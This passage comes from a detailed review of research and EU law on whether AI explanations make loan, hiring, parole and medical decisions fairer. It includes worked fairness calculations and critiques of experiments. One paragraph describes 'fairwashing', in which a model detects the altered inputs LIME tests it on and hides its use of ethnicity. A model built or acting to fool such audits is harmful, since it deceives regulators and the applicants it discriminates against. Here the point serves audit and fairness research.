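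Tong and colleagues are inconsistent about the role of the training data. In the abstract, they report that keeping a difference seemed fairer, especially when it matched an imbalance in the data, but in the introduction they report that people accepted differences less when they blamed imbalanced data for them. Participants only rated systems and made no decisions about patients, so the study could not test whether decisions became more or less fair.

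### Measuring fairness with counts

Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for a loan, and we know who would repay.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 28 |
| Would repay, rejected | 6 | 12 |
| Would default, approved | 6 | 12 |
| Would default, rejected | 34 | 48 |

The approval rate is the share of all applicants who get a loan. The true positive rate is the approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is the approval rate among those who would default. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay. Researchers compare each rate between the groups.

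The approval gap is 20 percentage points. Suppose the officer closes it by approving 50 people from each group. She rejects 10 of the approved applicants in group A at random, typically 9 who would repay and 1 who would default. She also approves 10 of the rejected applicants in group B at random, typically 2 who would repay and 8 who would default.

| Measure | A before | B before | A after | B after |
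|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 20% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Precision | 90% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong decisions | 12 | 24 | 20 | 30 |

The gaps in approval and true positive rates have disappeared, but the gaps in false positive rates and precision have grown. The officer now makes 50 wrong decisions instead of 36, with more in both groups. Group B also has eight more people with loans they cannot repay.

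She could have reached the same approval rates with fewer errors, 24 in total, by rejecting all 6 defaulters and 4 others in group A and approving 10 of the 12 people in group B whom she had wrongly rejected. The approval gap is the same after either correction, so it can't be used to tell which one leaves fewer errors.

An officer who approved exactly those who would repay would still have an approval gap of 20 points, because 60 people in group A would repay and 40 in group B. Such differences in repayment rates also make some fairness measures incompatible. If the true positive rate were 80 percent and the false positive rate 20 percent in both groups, precision would be 86 percent (48/56) in group A and 73 percent (32/44) in group B. So when a study reports only one fairness measure, that measure may have improved while others did not.

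A bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It can calculate approval rates and precision from its own records, but it has to estimate the other two rates.

None of these gaps proves that ethnicity influenced a decision, and equal rates don't rule it out, since an officer might reject five people because of their ethnicity and approve five others for the same reason. A more direct test is to change only the protected attribute and see whether the decision changes, as Mayne and colleagues did when they swapped the sexes in a moral dilemma. If the decision changes for 8 of 200 applications, the attribute affected at least those 8 decisions. Software can process the same application twice, but an officer would remember it, so researchers have to randomly assign the two versions to different officers.

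This test comes closest to the definition of the ethical criterion, but it misses indirect discrimination. If the model uses an applicant's address as a stand-in for ethnicity, changing the ethnicity alone won't change the prediction. It may also be unclear what changing "only" the attribute means. For example, researchers who change a woman's file to a man's have to decide whether to leave in the years she spent at home with her children.

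### Three premises about explanations and fairness

The argument that explanations make decisions fairer has three premises:

1. The explanation shows what the model used.
2. The decision-maker recognises which of those grounds are improper.
3. She corrects for the improper grounds in the right cases and by the right amount.

If all three are true, her decisions will depend less on improper grounds. But the argument covers only the model's bias. A prejudiced officer could follow all three steps and still apply her own prejudices to the corrected advice.

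The main objection to the first premise is that an explanation may not reveal the improper reason for a decision. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, notes that a bank would probably not give its model an applicant's race. The model could still learn proxies such as a name, an address or a combination of features that nobody knows is linked to race. The bank could check explanations for known proxies, but it might miss others, because people use complex models to find patterns they cannot find themselves.

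An explanation may omit an attribute even when the model uses it. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, point out that a feature's SHAP score shrinks when the data include other features closely related to it. Suppose nationality lowers an applicant's score by 12 points and is the first reason listed. If the bank adds country of birth and first language to the data, a retrained model might attribute 4 points to each of the three. An explanation that lists only the largest influences could then omit nationality, although foreigners would still lose 12 points in total.

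An explanation can sometimes reveal that a model is unfair, such as when the model uses a protected attribute or an obvious proxy for one, but it cannot prove that a model is fair, because other proxies may be hidden. Comparing error rates between groups is a better test for hidden proxies than reading explanations.

People also disagree about which grounds are improper. Tong and colleagues discuss records of defendants assessed by COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Police had rearrested 21 percent of the Black defendants and 12 percent of the White ones. Some people would want predictions to reflect that difference, while others would blame it on uneven policing. An explanation may show that a model relied on such data, but people would still disagree about whether it should. The purpose of a decision matters too. An official might think it wrong to use age to refuse someone a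 job but right to use it to offer extra help in finding one. Some grounds are restricted by law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids fully automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin.

The third premise fails if people recognise an improper ground but correct for it badly. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 70 percent. The model gives two foreign applicants 68 and 55 percent, and an explanation correctly shows that nationality lowered each estimate by 4 percentage points. Without that reduction, the estimates would be 72 and 59 percent, so only the first applicant should get a loan. An officer who approves both to make up for the bias is right about the first applicant but wrong about the second. She could find out which one to approve by rerunning both applications without nationality.

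Failures at each step add up. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 100 people because of their nationality, and the explanation reveals this in 50 of the cases. If the officer objects to 30 of those rejections and finds the right remedy for half of them, she will correct only 15 of the 100 errors. If she also overturns more than 15 sound decisions, the bank will make more mistakes than it did without the explanation.

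### When explanations match existing beliefs

An explanation might also strengthen a decision-maker's prejudices. Wan and colleagues argue that people become relatively more confident in a prediction when the reasons given for it match what they already believe. For example, a model might predict equally good performance for two job candidates, one because of a doctorate and the other because of an online course. A manager who already values doctorates would feel surer about the first candidate and hire that person.

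The same could happen with a protected attribute. An explanation might show that a model rated someone as likely to stay unemployed because they were over 56. This describes what influenced the model, but an official may take it as proof that age itself keeps people out of work. The explanation would then meet the first premise, because it shows what the model used, but the official would see the improper ground as a good reason.

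Wan and colleagues tested how explanations affect confidence in six job centres in a European country between October 2019 and June 2020. Counsellors judged whether each newly registered person had a low, medium or high risk of being unemployed for a year or more. They saw a model's assessment, kept or changed it, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In three of the centres, they also saw which six of 95 features had the most influential SHAP scores.

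The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their final assessments. They identified the seven features that best predicted those assessments, including age and receipt of a welfare payment, and counted how many were also among the model's six most influential features. The table shows average confidence, calculated from their results.

| | No matching features | Four or more matching features |
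|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| With explanation | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Explanations lowered counsellors' confidence by 0.25 points when no features matched and raised it by about 0.03 points when four or more did. The researchers report the difference of 0.28 points as the effect, and almost all of it came from the drop in confidence when nothing matched. The effect shrank to 0.08 points when they compared four or more matches with one or none.

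The experiment has other weaknesses as a test of bias. Only six centres took part, and every counsellor in a centre was in the same condition, so differences between centres may have affected the results. The researchers consider this unlikely because the effect grew with the difference in the number of matches. Counsellors also made their final assessments after seeing the model's, so some of their "beliefs" may have come from the model. The researchers did not show that the higher confidence was unjustified or that it led to unfair treatment. A counsellor with good reasons for a belief may be right to feel surer when a model's assessment matches it.

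The counsellors' changes to the model's assessments show how hard it is to identify an improper ground for a decision. Non-EU citizenship was among the features that most consistently led them to raise the estimated risk. This could reflect either prejudice or knowledge of obstacles that the model underestimated. It would also matter whether a higher rating brought a person more help or less.

### Explanations owed to the person affected

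An explanation can help the officer making a decision, but many people think the rejected applicant is owed one too, whether or not it changes what the officer does. Without reasons, the applicant cannot correct a mistake in her data, argue that a reason was improper or decide whether to go to court. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes this case for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing.

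EU law now recognises such a right for some decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from a mobile phone company's refusal to give a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The credit agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

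On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she could not easily understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

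The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, and the Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. But a true counterfactual can still hide an improper ground. A customer may be told, truthfully, "you would have got the contract if you had earned €300 more a month" when she would also have got it as a man. The duty to tell her which data the agency used matters because she needs to know that it also used her sex.

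She may also have no way to check whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to provide the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and a list of other people's scores for comparison. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require the agency to give her all of this. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the agency must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance just because access would reveal a trade secret.

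This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Under an earlier ruling, a credit score counts as such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. But an applicant may not have this right if a loan officer genuinely weighs the score against other evidence.

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, education and access to essential services.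 Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not exempt a system from this category.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026), but the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted an amendment that postponed the rules for classifying these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86 or its date, so the right may formally apply already, even though the rules that determine which systems it covers do not yet apply. The right also applies only where no other EU law provides it, and AlgoSoc expects its practical effect to be limited.

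A legal right to an explanation does not guarantee fairer decisions. An applicant may receive a faithful explanation of a biased decision and never challenge it, or she may decide not to challenge it because she believes a plausible but false explanation. An explanation can therefore satisfy either the legal right or the ethical criterion without satisfying the other.

### The argument that explanations have no ethical value

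Robbins argues that the explanations current methods can give are never ethically necessary. He considers only methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain single outputs of a model after the fact. He first asks whether people can verify the output. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right. The biopsy gives the doctor all the control she needs, so knowing that the model responded to the mole's edge adds nothing of ethical value, though it might suggest a hypothesis for cancer researchers.

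Other outputs cannot be checked in this way. If a model picks someone as the best candidate for a job and that person does well, another candidate might still have done better. People therefore have to judge the reasons for the choice, and an explanation seems most useful here. But Robbins compares it to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. Nobody can tell whether the guess is good. He also likens an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody can read, because the model's patterns do not correspond to human concepts.

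The biopsy example is weaker than it looks, because doctors may never check a mole that the model classifies as harmless, though they will probably check one it classifies as cancerous. If the model misses more cancers on dark skin, those patients will go untreated and nobody will notice at the time. Robbins himself mentions that the accuracy of such models varies with skin colour. Lenders have the same problem, since they may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

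The comparison with translation also goes too far, because researchers can expose some false explanations by testing them on changed inputs, even if they cannot read the model's "language". Robbins's argument about proxies is stronger, since no list of features can assure an officer that a model uses nothing improper. But he treats this lack of assurance as if it removed all of an explanation's ethical value. An explanation that exposes one improper reason for a decision helps the people that reason would have harmed, even if other improper reasons remain hidden.

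Robbins also says little about what the rejected applicant is owed. He mostly asks whether an explanation gives the system's user more control, but the applicant has no control and usually cannot verify anything. In his conclusion, he accepts that explanations are essential in some contexts and recommends avoiding opaque models there. Instead of using an opaque model, a bank could approve anyone who earns over €5,000 a month, or over €3,000 with no debts. Robbins calls this example "clearly problematic" as a lending policy, but the bank could then give each rejected applicant the actual reason, as the Court requires, and the applicant could argue that the rule is unfair.

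## Experiments on whether explanations reduce bias

An explanation that reveals an improper basis for a prediction helps a rejected applicant only if the decision-maker notices the problem and then decides differently. Early experiments measured only whether people noticed, but later ones also recorded their decisions. In the later experiments, people who recognised that a model was unfair often followed it anyway, or overruled it more often without getting better at identifying its mistakes.

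### Noticing that a model is unfair

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted from COMPAS records whether defendants would reoffend. Half saw a model trained on the original records, which rated Black defendants as riskier than otherwise identical white ones. The other half saw a model trained on records that the researchers had altered to remove most of this effect. Each participant judged six defendants, including two borderline cases in which changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction.

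The explanations came in four styles. Two described the model in general, one by listing the weight of each feature and the other by summarising the records of past defendants in each category. The other two concerned the individual defendant, one by showing the outcomes of similar defendants and the other by naming the changes that would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

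Participants rated the original model as less fair than the altered one, and the borderline cases as less fair than the others. Individual explanations revealed the difference between cases better than general ones. Counterfactuals were the most revealing, such as the statement that a defendant called Nolan would have received a favourable prediction if he had been white. But they lowered the ratings only of participants who already thought it wrong to use race. The third of participants who considered using race fair or were neutral did not rate the original model as less fair than the altered one.

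The finding about counterfactuals is tentative because it was statistically significant only when Dodge and colleagues took people's views on race into account. Participants also made no decisions after seeing the explanations, so the experiment could not show whether noticing unfairness leads to fairer treatment.

### When a proxy stands in for the protected attribute

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured both perceptions and decisions. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, and treated a favourable prediction as an approval. In each set of ten applicants, the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women. Women's approval rate was two-thirds of men's, below the four-fifths threshold used in US anti-discrimination law.

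Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which could act as a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. The explanations were bar charts showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model favoured men. They also told some of the participants who saw universities which universities were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

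The table shows the statistically significant effects. The approval ratio is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men.

| Comparison | Gender shown: model seen as less fair? | Gender shown: approval ratio | University shown: model seen as less fair? | University shown: approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, before any disclosure | Yes | Fell | No | Fell |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | No | No change | No | No change |
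| Bias and proxy disclosed, no explanations | – | – | Yes | No change |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | No | No change | Yes | Rose |
| Bias and proxy disclosed, with explanations | – | – | Yes | Rose |

When the chart listed gender, participants noticed the unfairness but still approved fewer women than participants who saw no chart. When it listed the university, they also approved fewer women but didn't notice anything wrong. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions, and some participants' comments fit this idea. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another, who knew about the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

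Disclosure seems to help in the last two rows, but it may only have undone the harm from the charts. People who had both charts and disclosures approved women at about the same relative rate as people who had neither. Every participant also received some kind of disclosure between the two sets, so practice could explain part of the change. In all conditions, people treated women and men more equally than the model did.

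The approval ratio needs careful interpretation because the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women repaid on time. Someone who approved exactly those who repaid would therefore have the same ratio as the model, and following the model's bias made people more accurate. Goyal and colleagues meant the difference to represent biased historical data, in which case accuracy is a poor guide too. The results do show that the charts led people to treat women more as the model did.

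The effect may outlast the explanations. In an earlier experiment by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin, which Goyal and colleagues describe, people bid in a simulated rental housing market. Explanations made their decisions more unfair, even after they could no longer see the AI's predictions or explanations.

### Overruling the right cases

Explanations that point to gender can also have the opposite effect. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), 600 people decided whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for each right answer. The AI's advice was right for eight biographies. Its six mistakes followed gender stereotypes, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

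The researchers trained two simple models that gave the same advice on all 14 biographies. One relied on words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "kindergarten", and the other on words associated with gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "dance". One group of participants saw the relevant words highlighted by LIME, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw the advice without highlights. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the highlights.

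The highlights did not make people more accurate. Participants were right 59.5 percent of the time with advice alone, 56.9 percent with the relevant words highlighted and 58.0 percent with the gendered words highlighted, and these differences could be due to chance. The AI was right 57 percent of the time.

The explanations did change the gender gap in errors. When people saw only the AI's advice, they mistook 41.3 percent of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9 percent of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words halved the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting relevant words widened it. Everyone judged the same 14 biographies, so differences between the biographies cannot explain these changes.

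Yet the gap narrowed because people made different mistakes rather than fewer. People who saw gendered words were more likely to overrule the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. They also mistook more men professors for teachers. For example, if the share of professors mistaken for teachers fell from 41 to 36 percent among women and rose from 22 to 27 percent among men, the gap would roughly halve without any reduction in total mistakes.

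Women no longer bear so many of the errors, which can reasonably be called an improvement if nobody can make the decisions more accurate. But this improvement depended on the AI's mistakes following stereotypes, and the researchers had chosen only mistakes of that kind. If the AI had been equally accurate for women and men, the same distrust could have created a new gap.

Participants rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 when they saw gendered words highlighted and 3.53 when they saw relevant words highlighted. Those who gave the lowest ratings overruled 52 percent of its advice, and those who gave the highest overruled 31 percent. As ratings fell in the group that saw gendered words, correct and incorrect overrides increased at about the same rate. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the business school of the University of Texas at Austin, that people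 overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often with gendered highlights than with relevant ones.

It is not clear why naming gender made people resist the AI in this experiment but follow it in the loan experiment. People may have accepted the loan predictions because the charts also listed legitimate grounds, such as employment and loan size, whereas the gendered highlights offered few such grounds. If so, the effect of exposing a protected attribute depends on what else the explanation contains.

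### Professionals in hiring, lending and medicine

The participants in these experiments were laypeople with little at stake. Professionals might resist a biased model better because they have more practice and know more about the law. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. Choosing a fairer model thus reduced bias in a way that the professionals' oversight did not, although the study compared two AIs rather than advice with and without explanations.

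*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CVs themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI alone did, and more deliberation led to fairer lists. This is a reason to test explanations that make recruiters deliberate, but not evidence that explanations have that effect.

In an experiment reported in *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), 410 human resources managers in Germany compared a plain AI dashboard with versions that also showed important features, counterfactuals or a summary of the model's criteria. The experiment examined how the managers interpreted and received these explanations, but did not test whether their hiring became less biased.

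The most direct test on professionals is a randomised study published in JAMA. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians in 13 US states descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. Without AI predictions, clinicians made the right diagnosis 73 percent of the time, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety.

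Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* reports that the researchers made some of the AI's predictions systematically biased, and that the explanations "did not help clinicians recognize" this. One likely reason is that an explanation of a single X-ray cannot show a pattern of errors across many patients. The study mainly measured diagnostic accuracy, so it is better evidence about detecting a faulty model than about treating groups equally.

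### Skewed advice and base-rate neglect

An AI can also strengthen errors of judgement that don't involve a protected attribute. In their experiment with colds, influenza and dengue, von Felten and colleagues tested whether advice from a model trained on data with class imbalance would make people neglect base rates. Class imbalance means that the data contain far more examples of one outcome than of others.

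The 46 participants learned that colds were the most common human disease, that influenza was common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each then judged 60 cases with a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and 60 with a model trained on about 90 percent dengue cases. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right half the time.

| Measure | Balanced model | Skewed model |
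|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice (RAIR) | 55% | 12% |
| Right first answers kept despite wrong advice (RSR) | 58% | 75% |

People rejected most of the skewed model's advice, including advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Yet the advice still raised the odds that they would answer dengue rather than a cold by roughly 58 percent, while the balanced model's advice lowered those odds by 21 percent. Over time, the skewed model also changed people's own judgement, making them more likely to suspect dengue before they saw its advice.

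Some of this may have been sensible learning, because the cases did not follow the base rates participants had been told. The balanced set contained the three diseases in equal proportions, so someone who came to expect dengue in the experiment was not necessarily reasoning badly.

The experiment offered no explanations, so it cannot show whether they would have helped. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that skewed training data may affect reliance more than explanations do, but they base this on a comparison with earlier experiments that used other tasks. They propose showing users how often each outcome occurred in the training data, for example as a grid of small icons. If nine of ten icons stood for dengue, users would at least know why the model diagnosed it so often.

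### The parole experiment

The most favourable result for explanations comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from COMPAS records. Criminal history is linked to race in those records, so the researchers broke the link by copying each history across both sexes and both ethnic groups, then added a name, an age and a photograph.

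Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a "fairness explanation". The explanation was a chart that appeared to show how biased the AI was against one ethnic group and which features contributed to the bias. The order of the three conditions varied.

The recommendations and charts contained no real information. The AI recommended parole equally often for candidates who later reoffended and those who did not, within each sex and ethnic group, so it was right half the time. The charts came from a random-number generator, and half of them showed high bias. Daish and colleagues did this to control what participants saw and to prevent a real model's biases from affecting the results.

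To measure bias, the researchers calculated the difference between each person's accuracy for men and for women, and did the same for the two ethnic groups. They ignored the direction of the difference because one participant's bias in favour of men could otherwise cancel another's bias in favour of women. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points. The last column is this reference's own calculation of the gap that an unbiased person would show by chance.

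| Condition | Decisions per group | Accuracy gap by sex | Accuracy gap by race | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| AI recommendations | 8 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Recommendations and fairness charts | 16 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 13.7 |

Daish and colleagues interpret the falling gaps as a reduction in bias. But an unbiased person's gap would also fall, because chance has less influence on an average of 16 decisions than on an average of 4.

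Suppose someone has a 60 percent chance of being right about any candidate, man or woman, which is close to participants' actual accuracy in all three conditions. With four men and four women, the chances of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 right in either group are 2.6, 15.4, 34.6, 34.6 and 13.0 percent. The two groups' scores then differ as follows:

- They are equal 28.0 percent of the time, for a gap of 0.
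- They differ by one decision 44.2 percent of the time, for a gap of 25 points.
- They differ by two decisions 21.3 percent of the time, for a gap of 50 points.
- They differ by three decisions 5.8 percent of the time, for a gap of 75 points.
- They differ by four decisions 0.7 percent of the time, for a gap of 100 points.

The average gap is about 26.7 points, although this person has no bias at all. In general, with n decisions per group and P(i) as the chance of getting i of them right,

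expected gap = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(i) × P(j) × |i − j| / n

The gap is 19.2 points with 8 decisions per group and 13.7 points with 16. Quadrupling the number of decisions roughly halves the gap.

All six observed gaps are slightly below the chance figures, which could happen if some kinds of candidate were easier to judge than others. Someone who is right about 80 percent of the candidates who did not reoffend and 40 percent of those who did is 60 percent accurate overall. If both groups contain the same mix, this person's expected gap with four decisions per group is 24.1 points instead of 26.7. So participants whose fairness never changed could have produced results much like these.

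The study's other measures have the same problem. When participants worked alone, their error rate for candidates who did not reoffend was based on only two such candidates in each group. An unbiased person who is wrong 40 percent of the time would show an average gap of 36.5 percentage points between the groups by chance. The observed gaps in the two kinds of error, by sex and by race, ranged from 29 to 40 points.

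Daish and colleagues anticipated the objection about unequal numbers of decisions. Before the experiment, they ran a simulation with synthetic data, and they report that the variability the design introduced was not significant. They do not give the simulation's results or say which measure it used. If it compared average accuracy, or gaps that could cancel one another, it would have shown no effect, because those averages, unlike the average size of the gap, do not depend on the number of decisions. Varying the order of the conditions doesn't solve the problem either, since everyone still made 8 decisions in one condition and 32 in another.

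They also report that the charts improved performance, because the share of parole denials that went to people who later reoffended rose from 45 percent when participants decided alone to 53 percent with recommendations and 63 percent with charts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent in all conditions. Half of the candidates reoffended, so at that accuracy participants must have denied parole to more reoffenders than non-reoffenders. The 45 percent therefore cannot be the share of all denials, which must be above 50 percent. An average of each participant's percentage could be lower, for instance if someone who denied nobody counted as zero, which would happen most often in the shortest condition.

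Participants in the study rated the system's usability at 65 out of 100 with the charts, compared with 73 with recommendations alone and 76 with no AI. They identified the amount of bias in a chart 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time. They agreed with the AI about equally often with and without charts.

This experiment cannot show whether fairness explanations reduce bias. Researchers could get a better answer from the same data by drawing eight decisions from each condition, with the same mix of candidates, and comparing the gaps again. Even if the gap were still smaller with the charts, the random charts could have worked only by reminding people to be fair. A new experiment would need equal numbers of decisions in each condition, charts that describe a real model, and another group that receives only the reminder.

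### Explanations that hide bias

A model can discriminate even when its explanations are accurate and show only factors that seem harmless. In the loan experiment, the charts correctly showed that an applicant's university had affected the prediction, but they did not show that the university was a proxy for gender.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanations would likewise have concealed the bias of a CV-screening program that Amazon built and discontinued in 2018. The program had learned from ten years of male-dominated hiring, and it downgraded CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". According to the paper, explanations of its rejections would have pointed to technical skills and university rankings rather than gender. This is conjecture, and a feature attribution might instead have highlighted "women's" and exposed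 the problem. Concealment is more likely when a model combines many words that each look neutral.

When a language model writes the explanation, the wording may also differ by group. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two equally qualified candidates whom an AI rejects, one with a stereotypically white male name and the other with a stereotypically Black female name. His explanation recommends reconsidering him once he has closed a gap in his qualifications, while hers only describes her as not meeting the requirements. Comparing rejection rates would not detect this difference because both candidates were rejected, but a recruiter might invite only the first to apply again.

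Developers can also hide bias. For example, a dishonest lender could build a model that detects the altered copies LIME tests it on and scores them by income alone, but still uses ethnicity for real applicants. LIME would then attribute the decisions to income. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several demonstrations that developers can engineer explanations to conceal the use of sensitive features. They also cite the term "fairwashing", from work by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, for misleading people about a system's fairness in this way.

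Their own experiment indicates how people would respond to a false explanation. The two models gave identical advice with the same stereotyped mistakes, but people thought the AI was fairer when the highlighted words looked relevant to the job. People who saw those words also corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men than people who saw no explanation, and the gaps between women and men grew. This means a harmless-looking explanation was worse for equal treatment than none. The model really did use the highlighted words, so these participants were not deceived. But people can respond only to the explanation they see, so a false one that looked the same should have the same effect.

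The loan experiment also measured trust. People became less convinced that the AI worked well when the charts listed gender. When the charts listed the university instead, people found the AI more predictable, and their trust fell only after the researchers revealed both the bias and the link between universities and gender. People who trusted AI more to begin with rated the model as fairer when the bias worked through the university, but not when the charts listed gender, so those most inclined to rely on the system are the least likely to notice hidden bias.

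## Testing all three criteria in one study, and what to do when they conflict

None of the experiments described so far measured all three criteria in the same people. A study of loan decisions could, because an applicant's sex should not affect the decision and a bank's old files record who repaid. The files have to come from people who got a loan, since nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

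### A study of loan decisions

Researchers randomly assign loan officers to four groups. The first group decides on applications without AI. The second sees a model's prediction for each application. The third also sees an explanation of the prediction, such as a bar chart of SHAP scores. The fourth sees the prediction with a placebo, the same chart with its scores shuffled among the features.

Every officer first judges the same number of applications, say 20, without help. They then go through them again with whatever their group receives and make a final decision on each. Those who see predictions also state how likely each prediction is to be right. The group without AI also judges the applications twice, so the researchers can measure how much people change their minds without advice.

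Afterwards, participants in the three groups with AI see an application with the model's answer and their group's kind of chart. They then see a changed version of the application without a chart and predict the model's answer.

Each application has two versions that differ only in the applicant's sex. Each officer sees one version of each application, ten from men and ten from women. The researchers run the model on both versions, so the advice officers see always comes from the model. They then compare how often officers approve the male and female versions.

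For each criterion, the study mainly compares the explanation group with the group that sees only the prediction. It then compares the explanation group with the placebo group to test whether the content of the explanation caused the difference.

| Feature of the study | What it measures | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Group without AI | Officers' own accuracy and bias | Crediting the explanation with the effect of the prediction |
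| Placebo group | Effect of the explanation's content | Mistaking persuasion for information |
| First answers | Calibrated trust: whether officers switch in the right cases | Counting agreement as reliance |
| Stated probabilities | Calibrated trust: whether expectations match the model's accuracy | Treating higher trust as better trust |
| Predictions for changed applications | Insight | Mistaking a feeling of understanding for understanding |
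| Male and female versions | Ethical decisions | Mistaking differences between applicants for unequal treatment |
| Equal numbers of cases | Ethical decisions | Mistaking a smaller chance gap for less bias |

Placebo groups are rare. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies from 2015 to 2019 and found only two that varied how faithful the explanations were. One of those found little difference in trust between real and placebo explanations.

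The officers have to give all their first answers before they learn anything about the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot experiment on apartment prices that shows why. Participants estimated a price, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate and moved on to the next apartment. Those who could see how a simple model worked soon gave first estimates closer to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned its formula, so their first estimates no longer showed what they would have thought without the model.

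An explanation should calibrate trust in both good and bad models, so the researchers should repeat the study with a worse model. This may conflict with advice from Stumpf and colleagues. For an experiment in which medical experts correct a model on 20 images, they recommend including only three mistakes, because more could quickly erode trust. But trust in a poor model should erode, and the repeated study should test whether it erodes more with a real explanation than with a placebo.

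### How many people the study needs

Suppose officers who see only the prediction are right 75 percent of the time, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 78 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none, and want an 80 percent chance (the power of the study) of finding the difference if it is real. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of independent decisions in each group:

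n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.78, the formula gives about 3,100 decisions.

Decisions by the same officer are not independent, however, because some officers are better than others. If the correlation between the results of any two decisions by one officer is 0.05, the researchers have to multiply the number by a "design effect":

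1 + (cases per person − 1) × correlation = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

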